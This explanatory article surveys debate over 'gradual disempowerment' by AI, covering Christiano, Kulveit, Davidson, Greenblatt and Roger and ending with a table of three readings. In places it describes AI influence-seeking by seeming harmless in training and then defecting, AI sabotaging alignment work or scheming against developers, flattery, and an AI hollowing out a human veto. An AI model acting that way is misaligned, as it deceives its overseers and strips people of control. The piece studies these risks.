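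This may well happen, but it partly supports Greenblatt's view. If aligned AI loses because it is too expensive, misalignment causes much of the damage, and a cheaper method of alignment would prevent it. Greenblatt had ruled out that case by assuming that alignment costs little. Krueger offered another story that he says involves no misalignment, in which someone accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI take over. The more people accept such deals, the harder it gets for anyone else to keep up without one. Davidson asked why these people couldn't hand over to an AI that represented their interests, and Krueger answered that they may have to choose between short-term and long-term aims.

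Later writers have kept Krueger's idea that human control is a competitive handicap. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies it to institutions. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, so institutions rationally remove it, and people eventually lose any way to contest the results. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) assumes people can switch AI off but lists several ways they could still lose their influence for good. Shutting the systems down might do too much harm. If a country switched off the AI that distributes its food, the shops might be empty long before anyone relearned the job. A human veto might also be uncompetitive, or people might never coordinate well enough. Duvenaud, Krueger, Kulveit and Raymond Douglas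 mentored the project, so the post develops their view and isn't independent support for it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanent loss, under which people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The off switch in the food example is a realistic means only if people can survive using it, and they might restore that option by training staff and keeping stocks. The harm a shutdown would cause is therefore a reason to prepare early, and it makes the loss permanent only if preparation also becomes impossible.

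### Christiano's earlier account

In his February post, Kulveit complained that some listeners thought he was retelling Christiano's account of influence-seeking patterns. That account is half of *What failure looks like*, which Christiano published in March 2019. The other half, "You get what you measure", is closer to gradual disempowerment.

Christiano starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which work, but it can't learn by trial and error whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. He expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society gets better and better at pursuing measurable substitutes for what people care about. In his scenario, police forces reduce recorded complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly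 profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. People try to fix the measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. States that slow down fall behind, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The influence-seeking half is about what training selects for. A system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well in training, because that gets it deployed. Developers who reward systems for seeming harmless may only teach the influence-seekers to seem harmless. These systems make themselves useful until a war or some other shock leaves people too weak to recover, and then many stop cooperating at once. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

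Much of this reappears in the gradual disempowerment paper, including wealth on paper, leaders with titles but no control, and competition that punishes caution. Christiano says that influence-seeking could arise in an economy of interacting agents as well as within one AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on the human power to overrule AI, calls his influence-seeking story the closest informal precursor to its own argument that people can keep formal authority after it stops being effective.

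The two accounts differ in the cause. Christiano attributes both halves of his to a failure to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI to try to do what its operators want. This is close to single-single alignment. When a commenter listed other dangers, such as groups using their AIs to build terrible utopias, Christiano classed several as separate problems, though he thought intent-aligned AI might help with them. Kulveit and his co-authors address one of those separate problems. They add that institutions have served people until now because they needed people, and that this need could disappear even if every AI obeyed its operator.

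Greenblatt distinguished the paper's story from "you get what you measure" in his first comment. He said the difference was important and that he had doubts, which may be mistaken, about the paper's version even if alignment remained unsolved.

### What "aligned" has to mean

Davidson argues in his notes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on misalignment or on power becoming concentrated among a few people. Kulveit answered that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks his argument still holds if an aligned AI is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without being egregiously bad. He agrees with Davidson if "aligned" means carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

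This concession narrows the dispute considerably. Under the strong definition, an aligned AI carries out humanity's considered wishes and would presumably not let institutions drift away from them, so the risk does reduce to misalignment. But people who say a company has aligned its chatbot rarely mean this. Under the strong definition, a tax office's AI that follows the law and every instruction from its managers would be misaligned if the office itself had stopped serving the public. That can be called misalignment, but more research on the AI's obedience wouldn't fix the problem.

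Davidson replied that if AI met even the weaker definition, resolving conflicts between its developers' wishes about as well as a fairly competent human, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he does about power-seeking AI in general. A commenter helped him clarify this comparison, since AI that well behaved wouldn't seize power either. Another commenter asked Kulveit whether the AIs in "you get what you measure" fall well short of his weaker definition. They seem to, because developers don't want advisers that deceive investors. But a developer might approve of a product that flatters its users, in which case the two accounts start to overlap.

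Davidson also doubts that a middling level of alignment would last. He imagines millions of AIs working on alignment for years, at more than a hundred times human speed, while gradual disempowerment unfolds. If they are aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement helps with the next. If they aren't, they may be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar story of AI seeking power, or they may be neither helping nor sabotaging it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice the second case, but allows that the middling level might persist.

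This applies mainly to alignment as a technical problem. Davidson says society might learn how to make AI truthful and loyal to people's interests and then choose not to. He tried to make the best case for that possibility and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. The companies deny this even to themselves, so their own staff lose honest advice too. A few truth-seekers keep their small share of the world's wealth by copying successful strategies, but they remain a minority and are outvoted on how humanity uses the resources of space. Davidson still guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

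Two papers from 2026 show that the word "aligned" can also hide a disagreement about whether people need to stay in control at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Davidson similarly warns that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *The Veto Variable* argues that even a single AI with no competitors and a correctly specified goal of human welfare could find it rational to leave people a veto in name while making it ineffective, because the welfare goal penalises this so little. If that is right, an AI could look after people very well and still disempower them. Whether such an AI counts as aligned depends on whether people want control for its own sake or only for what it gets them.

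Reducing gradual disempowerment to misalignment is a rounding error if it drops something that would change a prediction or a remedy. Someone who takes the paper's argument as one more reason to make AI obey its developers has dropped both. According to the paper, every AI system in a ministry could pass its obedience tests while citizens lost influence over the ministry, and the remedy would have to include changes to the ministry. Greenblatt and Davidson address that prediction but argue that it is unlikely to come true, because people with loyal AI would see the loss coming and have the means to prevent it. Evidence that keeping people in charge still puts an organisation at a disadvantage, even when its AI is aligned, could show they are wrong. Krueger's model assumes such a disadvantage without measuring it.

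## Is gradual disempowerment just a few people gaining power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts much of the paper's account of how ordinary people could lose their influence, including its argument about the state. On his reading, power would shift from most people to a few. He doubts that the owners of capital and the people who run states and AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI was misaligned.

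To people outside that small group, the two outcomes may feel much the same. But if a few people still hold power, they can change course and others can pressure them to do so, whereas if nobody holds power, there may be no one to persuade.

### Where the money goes

Davidson thinks the paper's economic argument skips a step in concluding that people will lose economic influence because they will stop earning wages. The money that firms save on wages still goes to somebody. If a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI, the drivers lose their pay and the shareholders earn more. As long as AI systems own nothing, all the income still goes to humans, though to far fewer of them.

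AI systems might earn wages too. Davidson argues that companies could quickly build more computers and run more AI on them, so competition might push an AI's wages down to the cost of running it, leaving it nothing to save. If wages stayed higher, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would show that monkeys have nothing to fear from humans, because humans would multiply until they had nothing to spare. Davidson replied that the human economy isn't set up to supply monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still supply people. The commenter answered that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and turn the surplus into lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs.

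A better objection from the same exchange is that AI-run businesses could blur the line between consumption and investment. A data-centre company might keep spending its profits on more data centres and call this growth, while its owners never receive any money. Davidson found this interesting because such spending could shift the economy towards AI systems' preferences, avoid tax, and happen even if no AI earned a wage. But shareholders can demand dividends, and an AI that obeyed them would pay. So the objection holds only if the owners don't notice, or if rivals that reinvest everything would drive a company that pays dividends out of business.

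Kulveit's main answer was that both property and taxation depend on the state. Shareholders own a company only as long as courts and police uphold their claim, so people who live on dividends or redistributed taxes need the state to keep upholding their claims. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, since property already depends entirely on the state. Somebody replying for Kulveit said that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

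That answer works for most people, but less well for the few who run the state, since they would decide whose property it protects. To reduce the dependence, Davidson also suggested that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI. The law would require people to invest the money and spend only the returns. This would spare them a yearly political fight over redistribution, but a government that no longer needed them could still repeal the law.

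### Who can buy shares

Kulveit also doubted that people could hold a representative share of an economy that was changing radically. Davidson replied that they could have AI invest for them, as venture capitalists do for clients now, and that only fairly egregious misalignment would prevent this. The person answering for Kulveit objected that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, whatever advice they got, and blamed consumer protection law and rules that discourage companies from listing on the stock market.

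That was in 2025, and it is now only partly true. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and xAI's owner, SpaceX, had gone public in June. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors. Canadians could request some through the investment platform Wealthsimple, according to Tremblay's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

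But public investors bought in late. Anthropic had a market value of over $1.3 trillion after its debut (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*), so earlier investors had already made most of the gains to that point. The new shareholders also have little say. They get one vote per share, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people hold 50.1% of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

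This fits Kulveit's point that people can receive income from something without controlling it. But seven people and a trust still have control, which is closer to what Davidson expects. Another commenter argued in 2025 that laws which stop most people from investing would stop AI systems at least as effectively, so they give AI no advantage over humans. Davidson concluded that such laws would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. He seems to be right, since unequal access to shares can explain why some people fall behind others but not why everyone would.

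### Who decides what people want

Davidson's argument about culture follows from his argument about money. If people have most of the money, they decide what sells, even if AI produces most of what they read and watch. He admits that AI could exploit psychological weaknesses, and says TikTok already does. But he expects the people it exploits to do visibly badly and lose status, while people who choose better things do well and others copy them. He calls this a reason to doubt the paper's argument, not proof that culture will stay healthy.

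Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture, when culture largely forms them. If AI produced most culture, it would influence what people wanted as well as what they could buy. For example, a child who grows up with AI companions that praise her every opinion may pay for more of the same as an adult, and companies will take her spending as evidence that they are giving people what they want.

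To show that influence doesn't need money, Kulveit pointed to anonymous Twitter accounts that people in India and Pakistan run. He said these accounts often influence the American right, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson replied that ideas that were bad for Musk had probably reduced his power, so they weren't a good example of harmful ideas winning. He also said that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, so they would still control what formed their preferences.

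The person standing in for Kulveit doubted that ownership would help, asking why people already produce clickbait. The owners would often be shareholders in companies competing for attention, and most of them would never choose individual articles or videos. They could get the profits they asked for while the business made their own culture worse. This is a stronger answer than the Musk example, which relies on a guess about what influences one man.

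A more hopeful commenter argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostile opinions, because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI could end that scarcity of talent. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, their share might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people could choose it if they liked it better. This assumes that they would like it better, but Kulveit thinks a culture made by AI might change what people like.

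Davidson also doubted that culture would change as much as the paper's scenario requires, because radical change often happens as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. Somebody replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they retire and lose touch, and that something similar would happen to nearly everyone in the paper's scenario.

Krueger complained that Davidson was assessing the economy in isolation, although the paper says losses in one area cause losses in others. He worried less about people missing out on a basic income than about the spread of the idea that AI should be given as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another healthy instead, since they start out healthy. The link between them doesn't settle this, because it could spread either damage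 or repairs. The paper's argument depends on the damage outpacing the repairs. Krueger thinks this could easily happen, while Davidson expects people's strong interest in keeping power to prevent it.

### Kings who lost their power

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose control. He asks how this would happen in practice to Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the chief executives of AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could get truthful advice and learn what was coming. They would be few enough to negotiate, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, they could punish anyone who broke an agreement. At worst, he says, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out and control whatever those systems had gained.

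Kulveit answered that people who hold formal power may not keep real power. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the charges and could spend the money, but the present king has essentially no control over either. If AI systems collected a country's revenue in its president's name, the president could end up in the same position.

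A commenter objected that British kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II, who also defied it, was replaced by a successor who accepted narrower powers. After the American Revolution and the execution of Louis XVI, later kings gave up the rest of their power when Parliament asked, because they knew what could happen if they refused. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems taking over some countries by force and others then surrendering, which is much closer to the usual story of AI takeover.

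The objection is valid but limited. Kulveit said only that his example shows a ruler can keep the title and lose the power, and it does show that. It doesn't support the idea that this can happen without conflict. And because Parliament gained the power the king lost, the example fits a shift from one group of humans to another better than a loss for everyone.

The commenter did see one peaceful part of the story. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them came to believe that ordinary people should have more power. AI systems that produced the most engaging culture might persuade leaders in the same way. The commenter hoped, but wasn't certain, that the AI systems would succeed only if giving up power was the right choice.

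### How would shareholders lose their purchasing power?

A long comment on the gradual disempowerment paper's LessWrong post, apparently by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, comes to much the same view as Davidson. Roger accepts that societies serve people partly because they need them, but expects the loss of that need to concentrate power among humans, or to benefit plainly misaligned AI, before it leaves every human without power. He bases this on three conditions that hold today and that he thinks will probably continue:

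- AI developers can prevent their systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements, if they want to. Roger is least sure of this one. He puts the chance that AI able to replace humans will scheme against its developers at perhaps 20%.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong rights, especially to property, before people are fairly confident that those systems share human values.
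- Countries don't reach the point where a war that could destroy humanity seems worth fighting.

Roger concedes that if any of these failed, the processes the paper describes would make it hard to restore. He would rather protect each of these directly, because losing one would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides the paper's.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions failing completely. Businesses do much of their harm through ruthless optimisation, without outright lies. Fear of war could put countries under pressure even if no war came. The co-author thought the condition about rights would fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to let AI make decisions they could no longer oversee. Another commenter added that an AI wouldn't need legal rights if somebody lent it their name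 and bank account.

The co-author also doubted that owners know what their property does, and admitted having little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing. A chief executive who did notice a harmful practice could stop it in one company, but not in rivals that had adopted it to stay competitive.

Roger answered that shareholders profit from companies they barely understand. If companies run by AI work like companies today, their owners will get most of the surplus and can spend it as they like. He asked how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. He wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI instead of shareholders or dictators.

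His question about shareholders is probably the hardest for the paper to answer, and nobody in the exchange gave the story he asked for. The commenter who mentioned bank accounts pointed to climate change, where governments know the danger and still do too little. That example shows that leaders can fail to prevent harm, but not that they lose their own wealth. The same commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, at about 40%. That figure combines the two outcomes, so we can't tell from it which is more likely.

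Davidson guesses that total disempowerment with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration, but he gives no calculation and had spent only a couple of days with the paper. Krueger objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst alternatives, and Davidson accepted this and qualified his text. If the chance of extreme power concentration were 10%, for example, the chance of such disempowerment would be 1%, which is still a lot for a loss that might be permanent.

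### Drift and coups

Power can become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Davidson finds the paper's argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while the owners of capital and the people in charge of AI keep theirs. He adds that this isn't "just another version of powergrabs". The elites needn't plan anything, because they gain by letting markets and culture take their course.

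An AI-assisted coup, by contrast, is a misuse of AI. A president might replace soldiers who could refuse an illegal order with AI systems that wouldn't. Courts could rule against the president, and officers could try to keep the soldiers. In the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds convincing, there may be no illegal order to refuse, so a law against coups wouldn't help.

He still considers coups more worrying because they would concentrate power further. He also thinks they are more urgent, since it may be too late to resist a coup by the time it is obvious. People could watch gradual disempowerment develop and respond with better knowledge and better AI. This is less reassuring for most people than for elites, because the people with the strongest reason to respond would be losing the means to do so. The few who kept their power would be benefiting from the change.

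The few people in power might not even look after everyone else. One commenter argued that rulers could easily afford to keep people alive but might prefer some form of successionism, the view that AI or other new beings should take humanity's place. Davidson thought the commenter underestimated how cheap it would be to keep everyone alive, even if each person could have as many as eight children. The cost may well be small, but people would then depend on the rulers' goodwill.

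The table shows one case under three readings. A state uses AI to assess taxes, draft laws and direct the police, and those systems serve the state as an institution. The state gets most of its revenue from AI companies. Elections continue, but after twenty years the results hardly affect what the government does.

One state, three readings (this reference's own comparison)

| Reading | Did an AI disobey? | Did anyone seize power? | Who holds power at the end? | What would help? |
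|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Yes. The systems pursued the state's revenue and security against their operators' intentions. | No person did, though the AI systems may have. | The AI systems | Better alignment methods, and a working way to correct the systems or switch them off |
| Power grab | No. The systems obeyed whoever had gained command of them. | Yes. A leader or small group did so deliberately. | That leader or group | Limits on who can command the state's AI, checks for hidden loyalties, and systems that refuse illegal orders |
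| Gradual disempowerment | No. The systems followed the law and their operators' instructions. | No | On Kulveit's view, the institution, with officials approving what its AI proposes. On Davidson's, a few officials and owners. | Ways for citizens to influence the state that don't depend on their work, such as a vote that can cut off its revenue |
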